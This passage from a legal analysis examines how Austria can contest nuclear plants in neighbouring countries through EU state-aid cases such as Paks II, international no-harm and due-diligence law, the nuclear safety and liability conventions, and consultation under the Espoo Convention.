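Austria had dropped its environmental case by the time of the appeal. *Judgment of the General Court (Third Chamber) of 30 November 2022* (General Court of the European Union, 2022) lists environmental protection and the polluter-pays principle in its headings, but the four grounds of appeal concerned procurement, proportionality, competition, and the definition of the aid. The Court of Justice accepted the first ground and did not need to examine the others. Austria had also not argued in the General Court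 that generating nuclear power at Paks broke any rule of EU law.

The two results are therefore consistent. Austria's main argument against Hinkley Point C required judges to overrule a state's choice of energy source. In the Paks II case, Austria identified a specific legal check that the Commission had failed to make, and which would also have been required for a gas plant or a motorway.

### Paks II since the ruling

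The annulment put Hungary's request back before the Commission, which must now include procurement in its inquiry. Soon after the judgment, Hungarian Conservative's *Energy or Energy Crisis?* pointed out that the ruling contained nothing directly adverse to Hungary apart from the renewed procedure. *The EU Court strikes down state aid for Paks II* (2025), from Joint Project, a network of anti-nuclear groups, predicted that the missing tender would put the whole project in doubt. Both were predicting the outcome of an inquiry that could still end in approval.

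Austria's victory in Luxembourg did not by itself stop work on the site. Workers poured the first concrete in February 2026, according to *Hungary weighs breaking with Rosatom as nuclear plant build tests Russian influence* (Digges, 2026), a report for the environmental organisation Bellona. By then Hungary had spent more than €2 billion, including about €1.1 billion paid to Rosatom. In the same month Energiaklub went to court in Hungary over a further state payment of 80 billion forints into the Paks II company, according to *paks ii*, a list of reports by the Hungarian news site 24.hu.

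The change of government in Budapest may matter more. Péter Magyar, who succeeded Viktor Orbán as prime minister in 2026, ordered a legal, financial and technical review of the project. According to a Russian state news agency report in ПРАЙМ's *В Венгрии рассказали о судьбе АЭС «Пакш-2»* (2026), his economy and energy ministry said in October that the review would not finish before the end of the year and that no decision would come until it did. The ministry named energy strategy and security of supply as the considerations.

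Reuters reported on 21 October that the Hungarian government was looking at other suppliers. Digges quotes Dmitry Gorchakov, a nuclear expert at Bellona, who thinks the anonymous reports may be part of the bargaining with Rosatom. Gorchakov estimates that changing the contractor would add another five to ten years, because Hungary would need a new design and a new approval. Hungary also depends on Rosatom for the existing plant, which runs on Russian fuel, and Rosatom is expected to help extend the plant's life. On 29 October the government sent parliament a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, which covers small reactors but does not settle the future of Paks II.

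Rosatom has an interest in keeping the Paks II contract because it is building no other nuclear power plant in the EU. In June it offered to let Hungary have the work examined and to answer questions about prices and deadlines. Its director, Alexei Likhachev, said in late November that Rosatom had no final plan for 2027 and was waiting for the review. Soha's *Dự án nhà máy điện hạt nhân gần 14 tỷ USD*, a Vietnamese report of his interview with *Izvestia*, adds that he feared the EU's proposed 22nd package of sanctions against Russia, which could obstruct payments to European contractors. All 27 member governments must approve that package, so Austria has a vote on sanctions that could affect the project, although it has no vote on the reactors' licence.

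Price, Russian influence and sanctions could end the project even if the reactors posed no danger to Austria. A better price could save it without reducing that danger.

### The sustainable investment label

Austria has also contested a cheaper form of support, the EU taxonomy, a classification system that investors can use to identify environmentally sustainable activities. To qualify, an activity must contribute substantially to an environmental goal, such as limiting climate change, and do no significant harm to the others. In 2022 the Commission added some nuclear and gas projects. A new nuclear plant qualifies only if it gets its construction permit by 2045 and its country has a detailed plan to have a disposal site for high-level waste operating by 2050.

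The label may make borrowing easier by attracting investors who want green assets, but it does not fund a plant or permit anyone to build one. In October 2022, Austria asked the General Court to annul the addition (case T-625/22). The court dismissed the case on 10 September 2025, one day before Austria won over Paks II.

This case dealt with risk more directly than the two subsidy cases, because the requirement to do no significant harm obliged the Commission to consider accidents and waste. The General Court accepted that nuclear generation emits almost no greenhouse gases, and it accepted the Commission's conclusion that no low-carbon alternative was available on a large enough scale to meet demand continuously. It also accepted the Commission's treatment of severe accidents and radioactive waste. But judges in such cases ask only whether the Commission made an obvious error in a complex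 technical assessment, so the ruling does not mean that the court itself found the accident risk acceptable for investors or neighbours.

Austria also argued that droughts and other effects of climate change would make nuclear plants less reliable, but the court thought this too speculative. Exceptionally low water in the Danube has since raised doubts about how the enlarged Paks plant would be cooled, which Digges reports as a matter for the Hungarian review. Operators usually reduce output when water is low, so this is more a reason to doubt the plant's value than evidence of danger abroad. An appeal to the Court of Justice would be limited to points of law and could not ordinarily reopen such technical findings.

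### The Czech request for Dukovany

The next dispute over aid could concern Dukovany, a Czech site less than 40 km from Austria. In April 2024, after an inquiry of almost two years, the Commission approved aid for one new reactor there. The Czech state would provide a subsidised loan, a 40-year price contract, and protection against later changes in law or policy. The government then decided to build two reactors and chose the South Korean company KHNP, which signed the contract in June 2025. The Czech Republic needs further approval for aid to the larger project, and Austria could challenge that approval in the EU courts.

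After the Hinkley Point C judgment, a claim that nuclear power is unsafe, unsustainable or unwanted by neighbouring states would almost certainly fail. Austria could use only part of the Paks II argument, because the Czech side invited EDF, KHNP and the American company Westinghouse to compete rather than simply accepting a builder named by the government lending the money. EDF lost and contested the award, and a Czech court briefly blocked the signing in 2025. If the choice of builder is inextricably linked to the aid, the Commission will have to examine whether the competition was lawful and explain its answer. It can do this if it is careful, and Austria would then have little left to challenge.

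### What a subsidy case can decide about risk

State aid law can determine whether a government may fund a reactor with public money in a particular way. A successful challenge can delay the money, force the Commission to reveal its reasons, and perhaps make a doubtful project too expensive. These gains are much more useful to a neighbour that wants the reactor stopped than to one that would accept a safer reactor, because the court cannot order a stronger containment or a lower accident frequency in exchange for approving the aid.

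Delay can even increase the danger. Hungary intended the two new reactors to gradually replace the four old ones at Paks, which have the same basic design as those at Dukovany. The flexRISK team assumed that a large release was about 110 times less likely at a VVER-1200 than at a Dukovany reactor. That comparison is very uncertain, but if it is roughly right and Hungary responds to a delay by running the old reactors for longer, Austria's win could increase the risk to Austrians. A licensing authority could at least compare the risks of the new reactors and of running the old ones longer. The judges in Luxembourg had no reason to, because neither risk affects whether Hungary should have held a tender.

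Whether EU state aid law applies to a plant also has little to do with how exposed neighbouring countries are to its risks. The law covered a subsidised plant in Somerset, 1,000 km from Austria, while Britain was subject to EU law, but it does not cover an old reactor near the border that runs without new aid. It offers nothing to people in a neighbouring country outside the EU.

The Hinkley Point C ruling leaves neighbouring states one more promising route. The Commission must refuse aid if the project breaks EU environmental rules, so a neighbour could challenge the aid by proving a specific breach, such as a missing or unlawful environmental impact assessment, instead of appealing to precaution in general. Britain's failure to consult other countries over Hinkley Point C shows that such breaches can occur even in a state with an experienced regulator. A successful challenge would attach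 a financial penalty to procedural duties towards neighbours, which usually carry none. The neighbour still could not decide how much risk is acceptable, because a state that carried out the assessment properly could build the same reactor with the same aid.

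## What does international law require of the state that builds?

A state that builds a nuclear plant must take reasonable care to prevent significant damage abroad. It has to study the risk and, if the risk is significant, consult its neighbours. It does not need their consent, and no treaty sets a maximum level of risk. EU law adds a common safety objective and leaves national regulators to apply it. If an accident happens, the main liability conventions allow states to cap what victims can claim, and victims must sue in the courts of the country where the plant stands.

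### From a smelter to a general duty

The duty to prevent harm goes back to a dispute over a metal smelter at Trail, in western Canada, whose fumes damaged farms and forests across the border in the United States. The two governments took the dispute to a tribunal, which held in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause injury by fumes in another state if the case is "of serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing. The tribunal also set emission limits for the smelter that varied with the weather.

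An international tribunal has set operating conditions for a plant because of harm to a neighbouring state. Both governments had given the tribunal that power, and it could measure damage that had already occurred. In Temelín's case, the governments have not given a tribunal that power, and there is no such damage to measure.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, later turned the Trail ruling into a general rule. The court traced this development in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The rule requires states to use "all the means at [their] disposal" to avoid activities on their territory that cause significant damage to another state's environment. It is part of customary international law, so it binds even states that have signed no treaty on the subject. It also applies before any harm has occurred, if there is a risk of significant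 harm.

A reactor will probably never have a large release, so it matters how the law treats unlikely disasters. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts that drafts rules for states to adopt, addresses this most fully in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). It considered probability and severity together and expressly included "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". Temelín fits that description even if its accident frequency is much lower than flexRISK's figure of once in 71,000 years per reactor. The articles also protect states that don't border the state where the activity takes place.

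The International Law Commission's articles on preventing transboundary harm are not a treaty. Pemmaraju, who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2023) that the UN General Assembly took note of them. The Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty based on the draft. Courts cite individual articles as evidence of customary international law, but a government can dispute the more specific ones, such as the time limit for a neighbour's reply.

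### What the World Court did with the rule

The Pulp Mills case shows what a neighbour can expect from a lawsuit. Argentina objected to a large mill that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. In 2010 the ICJ found that Uruguay had broken its duty to inform the joint river commission before authorising the works. But Argentina had not proved that the mill was polluting the river unlawfully. The Court treated its finding of a breach as a sufficient remedy, and the mill kept running.

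The second judgment, from 2015, dealt with two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua. Costa Rica had built a road along the San Juan River without an EIA and claimed that an emergency excused it. The Court disagreed and found a breach, but Nicaragua could not prove that the road had caused significant harm. Nicaragua had not needed an EIA for its own dredging of the river, because the dredging posed no risk of significant harm to Costa Rica.

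The 2015 judgment also set the order of the procedural duties. A state first checks whether a project carries a risk of significant harm abroad. If it does, the state must carry out an EIA. If the EIA confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the neighbour where this is necessary to decide on preventive measures. The first step is the weak point because the state that wants the project makes the check. A state that assumes only a small release could conclude in good faith that it need not notify anyone.

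In both cases a government won on procedural grounds and received a declaration. Neither judgment stopped the project or set a standard for how safe it had to be.

### What due diligence demands

The duty to prevent harm is a duty of conduct, so whether a state has breached it depends on the care the state took, not on whether an accident happened. Lawyers call the required level of care "due diligence", and the International Law Commission described it as the care expected of "a good Government".

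Due diligence needs a definition, because every government thinks it is careful. The *Alabama* arbitration of 1872 concerned warships that British yards had built for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care a government ordinarily takes in its domestic affairs. The tribunal distrusted that national standard and noted that a state must amend its laws if they are inadequate. A licensing state therefore cannot defend itself merely by showing that it followed its own Atomic Act.

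In the climate opinion, the ICJ listed what due diligence involves, and most of it applies to reactors. A state needs laws, a regulator and enforcement. It must seek the scientific information it needs to judge the risk, keep up with new knowledge, and use readily available technology to reduce the risk. It must take account of current international standards, including non-binding ones. Scientific uncertainty does not excuse delay where the possible damage is serious or irreversible. Richer states have to do more than poorer ones, and the standard rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm.

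The Court called the standard for climate change "stringent", partly because the science is so well established. That finding does not automatically apply to nuclear plants, but the International Law Commission had already said that ultrahazardous activities require much greater care in making and enforcing rules.

The Czech Republic has a nuclear law, a specialised regulator and safety reviews every ten years, so it would be hard to argue that it takes no care over Temelín. Austria would have a stronger case against a specific failing, such as a known weakness that the regulator had ignored or a precaution that comparable plants had adopted long ago and Temelín had not. The disputed steam valves might once have supported such a case, but the Czech side could have pointed to tests of similar valves and a reasoned decision by its regulator. International judges would probably have accepted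 that defence, because due diligence rarely requires one particular engineering solution.

The standard is more useful after an accident has exposed a failure. In November 1986 a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel poisoned the Rhine, and Switzerland acknowledged that it had not regulated the industry carefully enough. Chernobyl had caused much greater damage across Europe that spring, yet no government brought an international claim against the Soviet Union, which paid other countries nothing. Farmers in Austria and West Germany got compensation from their own governments.

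### Why consultation is not a veto

The leading case on consultation concerns water in the Pyrenees. France wanted to divert the outflow of Lake Lanoux, which fed a river that runs into Spain, through a power station in another valley. It promised to return the same amount of water to the river upstream of the border. Spain argued that the scheme needed its agreement, but an arbitral tribunal ruled for France in November 1957.

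In *Lake Lanoux Arbitration (France v. Spain)*, the tribunal found no right of veto in custom or in the treaties between the two countries. Requiring prior agreement would amount to such a right, because a state could lose its right to act through another's "unconditional and arbitrary opposition". Spain was still entitled to information and to judge for itself which of its interests the scheme affected, and the talks had to be genuine.

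Lake Lanoux is a weaker precedent for nuclear power than it may seem. Spain was going to get all its water back, and the tribunal noted that Spain had not clearly claimed that the works would create an abnormal risk, which is what a reactor's neighbours complain about.

The International Law Commission nevertheless reached the same conclusion for hazardous activities. Under its articles, the state planning the activity must notify its neighbours, send them the technical information behind its risk assessment, and wait up to six months for a reply before authorising the activity. Either side can request consultations. If these fail, the state may still go ahead, since otherwise the neighbour would have a veto, but it must take the neighbour's interests into account. A neighbour that received no notice and has good reason to fear harm can also demand consultations, and can ask the state to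 suspend the activity for a reasonable period while they take place.

The articles also list what the two sides should weigh, including the degree of risk, the benefits to the state that builds, and whether another activity could replace the project. Two other factors would be awkward for Austria and the Czech Republic to discuss. One is the standards that the exposed state applies to the same activity at home, since Austria bans nuclear power. The other is whether the exposed state will help to pay for prevention. If Austria wanted a precaution beyond what the Czech side had to provide anyway, an offer to share the cost would make the request harder to refuse.

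The International Law Commission proposed an impartial fact-finding body for disputes that the parties could not settle. Each state would name one member, and those two would choose a chair from a third country. The states would have to consider the body's recommendations in good faith. Such a body could have been useful in 2001, when Czech and Austrian engineers disagreed about the pipes at Temelín and the European Commission had no mandate to judge who was right.

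### Two treaties with little force

The Convention on Nuclear Safety of 1994 turns part of this general law into a duty for nuclear states. Under Article 17, on siting, a party must have procedures for consulting other parties "in the vicinity" of a proposed plant if the plant is likely to affect them. On request, the party must also give them enough information to assess the likely effect on their territory.

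That last part is valuable because it lets the neighbour do its own analysis instead of relying on the applicant's. But the article covers only proposed installations. The convention took effect in 1996, a decade after building work began at Temelín, so Austria could not use Article 17 to reopen the choice of site. The article also does not define "vicinity" or specify what should happen if the neighbour's assessment is much worse than the applicant's. The Espoo Convention has a more detailed procedure.

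For plants already running, the Convention on Nuclear Safety relies mainly on peer review. Every three years, each party writes a report on its nuclear safety. The others send written questions and discuss the answers at a meeting in Vienna. Austria may question the Czech report even though Austria has no power reactors. The discussions are confidential, the meeting cannot impose penalties, and a party that disputes the meaning of the convention is entitled only to further consultation.

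After the Fukushima accident, Switzerland proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to require that new plants be designed to avoid large radioactive releases and that existing plants be improved with the same aim. The United States and Russia were among the states that opposed the amendment. In February 2015 the parties adopted similar wording, but only as the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding.

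The other treaty was a response to Chernobyl, where a reactor exploded early on 26 April 1986. On the morning of 28 April, instruments at Sweden's Forsmark plant, over 1,000 km away, detected contamination on a worker's shoes, and Swedish officials began asking where it came from. The Soviet government made a brief public announcement that evening, almost three days after the explosion and only a day before the cloud reached Austria. Governments had lost time they could have used to check milk and keep cattle indoors.

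States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, and it took effect a month later. A state must notify the countries that an accident may affect "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The state must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then send whatever information would help them limit the consequences, such as the estimated release and the weather.

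The duty to warn other states of an accident is the least controversial in the field, because a warning places little burden on the licensing state and does not restrict its choice of energy. But the duty depends on honesty, because it applies only if a release could matter for radiation safety abroad, and the state where the accident happens makes that judgement first. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe, including in Austria, detected radioactive ruthenium-106. Analysts traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and notified nobody. The amounts were harmless in Europe. The episode suggests that shared monitoring networks may protect neighbours at least as well as the treaty does.

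### The European safety objective

EU rules go further. The Nuclear Safety Directive of 2009 required every member state to have an independent regulator and a national safety framework. The Fukushima accident showed how few requirements it set for the reactors themselves, and the member governments amended it in 2014. The directive now requires plants to be designed, built and run to prevent accidents and, if one happens, to avoid large radioactive releases and releases that come too early for emergency measures to be taken.

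The objective applies in full to reactors first licensed for construction after 14 August 2014, so it covers new units at Dukovany and the small reactor planned at Temelín. For older plants, it is only a reference for the "reasonably practicable" safety improvements that operators must make. Operators must also reassess each older plant at least every ten years.

Austria has more to gain from this directive than from any of the older Euratom rules. But the directive still sets no maximum accident frequency, so a regulator that accepts a claim of practical elimination can find that the design meets the objective.

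Peer review gives other countries a way to test such judgements. The model was the "stress tests" that EU leaders ordered in March 2011, two weeks after the Fukushima accident. Operators examined how their plants would cope with earthquakes, floods, and the loss of electricity and cooling. National regulators checked the results, and teams from other countries then reviewed the regulators' work. ENSREG, a group of national officials to which Austria belongs, organised the reviews. The tests did not cover terrorist attacks, which governments discussed separately and mostly in private.

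One result concerned filtered vents, which let operators release gas from a containment if pressure builds up after a meltdown, to keep the building from failing. The filter holds back most of the caesium. The Commission reported in October 2012 that 32 reactors in the EU had no such system. Krško, Slovenia's only nuclear power plant, fitted one in 2013. The operator of Sizewell B in Britain studied fitting one but decided against it, judging the cost out of proportion to the small reduction in risk.

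Foreign reviewers could raise the same point at both plants, but the comparison shows that in each case the operator and the national regulator decided what to do about it. Peer review alone did not cause the change at Krško, since the Slovenian regulator had demanded a programme of upgrades within months of Fukushima. The two outcomes also don't prove that Slovenia was careful and Britain careless, because the plants differ and Sizewell B added other equipment against severe accidents.

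The 2014 amendment made such reviews regular by requiring member states to examine one technical subject together at least every six years. They chose the ageing of plants for the first review, in 2017–18, and fire protection for the second, which began in 2023. Each state publishes an assessment, answers questions from the others, and prepares a plan to deal with the findings. The directive also requires outside experts to review each national regulator at least every ten years.

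### Do common standards replace a say?

Poland argued in the Temelín case that common standards and shared information protect neighbours, and this argument has become stronger since 2009. Austrian officials now help to supervise the reviews, and foreign engineers can question the Czech regulator. If these arrangements make the plant as safe as it can reasonably be, a further right for Austria might only add delay. Technical experts may also protect people in Linz better than an Austrian minister under electoral pressure.

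The stress tests also revealed weaknesses that national regulators had tolerated for years. They covered old plants too, where treaty rights to consultation offer neighbouring states little.

However, common standards address the quality of safety work, and each state still decides how much risk should remain. Like the Czech Atomic Act, the directive does not specify how much weight the operator and its regulator must give to harm abroad when they compare an improvement's cost with its benefit. A filter or an additional valve might be worth buying if they counted damage in Austria in full, but might not be if they looked mainly at their own population. Peer reviewers normally discuss the engineering and do not check that calculation.

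Shared standards can therefore make up for much of the neighbour's lack of expertise and access, but not for its lack of influence over the final trade-off. A modest improvement would be to require operators to count foreign and domestic harm equally and publish the result. The licensing state would still make the decision, but Austria could see whether its citizens had been left out of the calculation.

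### Who pays after an accident?

The liability conventions are older than most of these safety rules. The Paris Convention of 1960 covers much of western Europe. The Vienna Convention of 1963 is open to all UN members, and the Czech Republic, Slovakia and Hungary belong to it. Both conventions make the operator liable without proof of fault. They also direct nearly all claims to the operator, so victims normally cannot sue the company that designed or supplied the reactor.

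In return, states may cap the operator's liability. The minimum amounts differ:

| Rules | Minimum liability per accident | Further public money |
|---|---|---|
| Paris Convention, as amended from 2022 | €700 million | Up to €1.5 billion in total for states in the supplementary Brussels Convention |
| Vienna Convention, 1997 version | 300 million special drawing rights (an IMF unit), roughly €350 million | The state may provide up to half of the minimum |
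| Vienna Convention, 1963 version | 5 million US dollars at their 1963 gold value | None |
| Austrian liability act of 1999 | No cap | Not applicable |

Countries can set higher limits or none, and Germany makes its operators liable without limit. A 2009 amendment to Czech law capped ČEZ's liability at 8 billion koruna (roughly €330 million). In the earlier example of €100 billion of damage in Austria, that would cover a third of a cent per euro lost, even if no Czech victim claimed anything. Damage on that scale is plausible. Fukushima's operator, which has unlimited liability under Japanese law, has paid more than 10 trillion yen (around €60 billion) in compensation.

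Under both conventions, victims must also normally claim in the courts of the state where the accident happened, which have exclusive jurisdiction. This is sensible because, if the money is limited, one court can divide it fairly, whereas competing courts might let the first claimants take everything. The conventions also forbid discrimination by nationality. But an Austrian farmer would still have to pursue a claim in a foreign legal system, perhaps alongside tens of thousands of others, against a company that is important to the state whose judges hear the case.

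Austria signed the Paris Convention in 1960 but never ratified it. After the Zwentendorf referendum it had no nuclear power industry to protect from large claims, and joining would have meant accepting the convention's liability caps and the jurisdiction of foreign courts. Its parliament passed its own liability act in 1999. People who suffer nuclear damage in Austria can sue there and ask the court to apply Austrian law, which sets no limit on compensation. They can also sue suppliers, and they can recover the cost of reasonable precautions and of restoring the environment.

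The Austrian act gives victims a much stronger legal claim, though it may not give them more money. Czech courts might refuse to enforce an Austrian judgment on the ground that the Vienna Convention gives them sole jurisdiction, and ČEZ's property in Austria would cover little of the damage. Outside the conventions, Austrians also lack an assured share of the limited fund, because the 1963 Vienna text does not clearly cover damage in states that never joined. Austria's choice is still understandable, because the conventions would have guaranteed victims very little compensation, while the act lets them claim for all their losses, even if payment is uncertain.

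The caps also affect the decision to build. An operator that will never pay for most of the damage has less financial reason to prevent it, and the uninsured part of the risk works like a subsidy from the people exposed. The government can justify that subsidy at home because its voters receive the electricity, but victims across the border, or their own government, must pay for the damage above the cap.

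### Ireland's case against Sellafield

Ireland, which has no nuclear power stations, tried to use the general law against Britain. In October 2001 Britain had authorised a plant at Sellafield, about 180 km across the Irish Sea, to make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel from uranium and recovered plutonium. Ireland feared radioactive discharges into the sea and accidents or attacks on the ships carrying the material.

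Ireland relied on the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which Britain had agreed in advance to compulsory dispute settlement. The lack of such an agreement had kept Austria's Temelín commitments out of court. The dispute Ireland submitted covered the plant, international movements of radioactive materials and the protection of the Irish Sea, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration, which administered the case. Because appointing the arbitrators would take months, Ireland also asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) in Hamburg for emergency measures. *The Mox Plant Case* (2003) records that Ireland wanted Britain to suspend the plant's authorisation immediately and guarantee that no radioactive material would move.

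ITLOS's *Order in the MOX Plant Case* (2001) granted neither of Ireland's requests. Britain had given an assurance that the plant would cause no additional sea transports before summer 2002, and the judges saw no urgent need to stop the plant in the short time before the arbitrators took over. But they ordered both states to consult at once, exchange information about the possible consequences for the Irish Sea, monitor the risks, and devise measures against pollution where appropriate. Each state had two weeks to report on what it had done.

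Within six weeks of starting its case, Ireland obtained a binding order to cooperate, which is more than Austria ever got from a court over Temelín. But the order required Britain only to consult Ireland, and the plant began operating that same month.

Britain had also argued in Hamburg that European treaties governed the main elements of the dispute, so Ireland was in the wrong court. ITLOS rejected this objection for the purposes of its provisional order. But in June 2003 the arbitrators suspended the hearing, because much of the Law of the Sea Convention was also part of EU law, and only the European Court of Justice could give a final interpretation of EU law. The European Commission then sued Ireland. In May 2006 the Court ruled that Ireland had broken its obligations under the EC and Euratom treaties by taking a dispute with another member state to an outside tribunal.

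Ireland withdrew its claim in 2007, and the arbitrators closed the case in 2008 without deciding whether Britain had assessed the risk properly. A separate Irish claim for commercial information about the plant had failed in 2003. Britain announced in 2011 that it would close the plant, which had never worked well and had lost its Japanese customers after Fukushima.

The ruling also restricts what Austria can do. Most disputes with the Czech Republic about a reactor would concern Euratom or EU environmental law, and Austria has to take those to the European Court of Justice. It could not ask an arbitral tribunal to rule on Temelín, as the Trail tribunal did on the smelter, unless the question lay outside EU law, even if the Czech government agreed. The Court can enforce its judgments with fines, and an arbitral tribunal usually cannot. But Austria would first have to identify a rule that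 the Czech Republic had broken, most likely one about the environmental assessment or who takes part in it.

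## How does consultation under the Espoo Convention work?

Under the Espoo Convention, a 1991 UN treaty, a state that plans a reactor must notify the countries it may harm, send them its environmental impact assessment (EIA), accept comments from their residents and discuss the project with their governments. The state planning the reactor then makes the decision itself. Austria is using these rights over a reactor of up to 470 megawatts (MW) that ČEZ wants to build at Temelín. Foreign comments have affected what ČEZ had to study but have not so far changed the reactor it is allowed to build.

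### From notice to decision

Article 1, reproduced in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1991), calls the state where the project is located the party of origin and the state likely to suffer its effects the affected party. The project may be a new activity or a "major change" to an existing one, but it must require a decision by a public authority, a condition that has mattered a great deal for old reactors.

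The party of origin first screens the project to check whether the Convention applies. Article 2(3) requires an EIA before authorisation if the project is listed in Appendix I and is likely to cause significant harm across a border. The list includes nuclear power stations, oil refineries, motorways and large dams.

If both conditions hold, the party of origin must notify its neighbours as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public. Article 3 of the *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (1991) also requires the notice to include a description of the project with any available information on effects abroad, the kind of decision the authorities may take, and a reasonable deadline for replying. The affected party then says whether it wants to take part. If it declines or misses the deadline, it loses the right to take part in the rest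 of the procedure.

A government that received no notice can ask for information under Article 3(7). If the two sides disagree about whether significant harm is likely, either can put that question to an inquiry commission of three experts. The experts do not judge whether the project should go ahead.

Next, officials decide what the assessment must cover, a stage known as scoping. The Convention does not prescribe scoping as a separate step, but many countries include it. It may be the neighbour's best opportunity to influence the assessment, because adding a question before a study begins is much easier than reopening the study afterwards. The party of origin supplies its timetable and further project information under Article 3(5). The affected party must provide data about its own environment on request, if it can reasonably obtain them.

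The applicant usually writes the assessment. Article 4 and Appendix II require the assessment to describe the project, the environment at risk, the likely effects and the measures that would reduce them. It should also cover reasonable alternatives where appropriate, and the option of not building. It must state the assumptions behind its predictions and identify gaps in knowledge. When the project is a nuclear plant, these last two requirements are the most useful to a neighbouring state because they give it a legal basis for asking how much radioactive material the applicant assumed would escape, and why.

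Under Article 2(6), the licensing state must give people in the affected country an opportunity to take part "equivalent" to that of its own public. This doesn't guarantee a high standard of participation. If the licensing state gives its own citizens a month and one hearing, people in the affected country can't demand more. They send their comments to the licensing state's authority, directly or through their own government. UNECE, the UN Economic Commission for Europe, which hosts the Convention's secretariat, explains that the authority must take these comments into account in its final decision.

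The governments hold their own talks under Article 5, which a separate UNECE brochure places after the public comments. They may discuss alternatives, ways to reduce harm, and monitoring paid for by the party of origin. They agree on a time limit at the start, so the affected party cannot use the talks to delay a project indefinitely.

Article 6 then requires the party of origin to take "due account" of the assessment, the comments and the talks, and to send the affected party its decision with reasons. An authority would break this rule by ignoring Austria's comments, but not by rejecting them after reading and answering them. Ten thousand identical emails carry no more legal weight than one good argument. The neighbour gains a written reason that its experts can examine and its politicians can criticise.

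Consultation can continue after the decision. Under Article 6(3), if either state receives important new information about harm abroad before work starts, it must tell the other, and either can then demand talks on whether to revise the decision. Article 7 lets the two states agree to compare the finished project's actual effects with the predictions.

### When is a nuclear accident "likely"?

The test of likely harm suits a paper mill, which discharges waste into a river every day, better than it suits a reactor. Even at the historical accident rate and with unfavourable weather, the chance that Austria will have to take protective measures because of two reactors is about 1 in 340 over 60 years, which nobody would ordinarily call likely. If states read "likely" literally, they would never have to notify anyone about a nuclear plant, and listing nuclear plants in Appendix I would be pointless.

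The Convention's compliance committee rejected the literal reading in 2008, in a case about a canal in the Danube delta. It concluded that a state should give notice even when significant harm is unlikely, and may omit the notice only if it can exclude such harm. *UVP für SMR Temelín und Tušimice* (Lorenz, 2026), written for anti-nuclear groups, reduces this to the rule that a new nuclear plant always falls under the Convention. That goes slightly beyond the text, but it is a sensible working rule. Notifying a country unnecessarily requires some translation and adds a few months, while leaving out a country at risk deprives its people of their only formal chance to comment.

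However, the low threshold applies only to notification. A state may notify its neighbours because it cannot exclude serious harm, then publish an assessment that does exclude it, based on the assumption of a small release. By then the neighbour has taken part and can only dispute that assumption.

The Convention sets no maximum distance between a project and the places it affects. Its definition of a transboundary impact requires only that the cause and the effect lie in different countries. Appendix III, which helps states to judge projects that are not on the Convention's list, mentions projects far from a border that have effects far from the site. The Finnish Environment Institute's *Guidance on the practical application of the Espoo Convention* (2003), which Finland, Sweden and the Netherlands prepared for the parties, treats long-range effects as a special case in which it is difficult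 to identify the activities responsible, define the affected area and manage a procedure with many participants.

For a reactor, the affected area is especially hard to define because weather sets no clear limit on how far contamination can spread. flexRISK still found occasional heavy contamination almost 300 km away, and a line drawn at that distance would exclude some places that contamination could reach in a rare storm. The easiest solution is to notify many countries and let each decide whether to respond. The Czech environment ministry received comments on the new reactor at Temelín from Austria, Germany and Slovakia, and also from Poland, which is much farther from the site than Austria is.

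### The parallel rule in EU law

The EU has written the same procedure into its EIA Directive. Article 7 requires a member state to inform another one whose environment a project is likely to affect significantly, let its authorities and public comment, and consult its government before granting permission. The duty arises when the state planning the project knows of likely effects. It also arises when another member state that is likely to be significantly affected asks to take part, which improves the neighbour's position because Austria, for example, doesn't have to wait for the Czech ministry to finish its own screening.

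The same documents are normally used under both laws. Land Oberösterreich (2024), the provincial government of Upper Austria, cited both the Convention and Article 7 when it announced that the first documents on the new Temelín reactor were open to the public.

The directive's main advantage is that courts can enforce it. The European Commission or another member state can sue a government that breaks it, and Article 11 gives affected people and environmental organisations a way to challenge decisions in the licensing state. Lorenz points out that the Aarhus Convention, the 1998 treaty on public participation, also gives them this right, but the Espoo Convention does not. The directive puts both treaties into effect within the EU. But Article 8 only requires the authority to take the results of the consultation duly into account, so a government that has consulted properly may still approve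 the reactor.

### Must a state consult before it runs an old reactor for longer?

Most of the reactors that worry Austria already exist, and many predate the Convention. Neighbours can demand an assessment only if keeping such a plant open counts as a new project. *Nuclear Power Plants Lifetime Extension* (Mraz, 2022) reports that about 120 nuclear units in Europe were more than 30 years old by 2022, while governments had started or completed cross-border assessments of longer operation for only a few plants. Those plants included Krško in Slovenia, Loviisa in Finland, Rivne in Ukraine and the four old reactors at Paks.

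The leading case concerns Doel, a Belgian nuclear plant near Antwerp and the Dutch border. A 2003 law required Belgium's reactors to close after 40 years, and Doel 1 stopped producing electricity in February 2015. Later that year, parliament allowed Doel 1 to operate for another ten years and Doel 2 for almost as long. The owner and the government agreed on €700 million of modernisation work, and nobody carried out an EIA first. Two Belgian environmental associations sued, and Belgium's Constitutional Court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

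On 29 July 2019, in case C-411/17, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the law and the works together formed one project. The court considered the project's environmental risks comparable in scale to those of first putting the reactors into service (*The Belgian law extending the operating life of nuclear power stations*, 2019). Belgium should therefore have carried out an EIA, including cross-border consultation, before parliament adopted the law. It could not postpone the assessment until the regulator issued a permit, because parliament had already made the main choice by then.

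The Court allowed an exemption from the EIA itself if a state shows that its electricity supply is reasonably likely to be at risk and that the project is too urgent to wait. That exemption does not remove the duties towards other countries under Article 7. Juliane Kokott, the Court's adviser in the case, had said she saw no way for a state to avoid the transboundary assessment, according to ClientEarth's *Advocate General recommends CJEU to correct its environmental impact assessment case law*.

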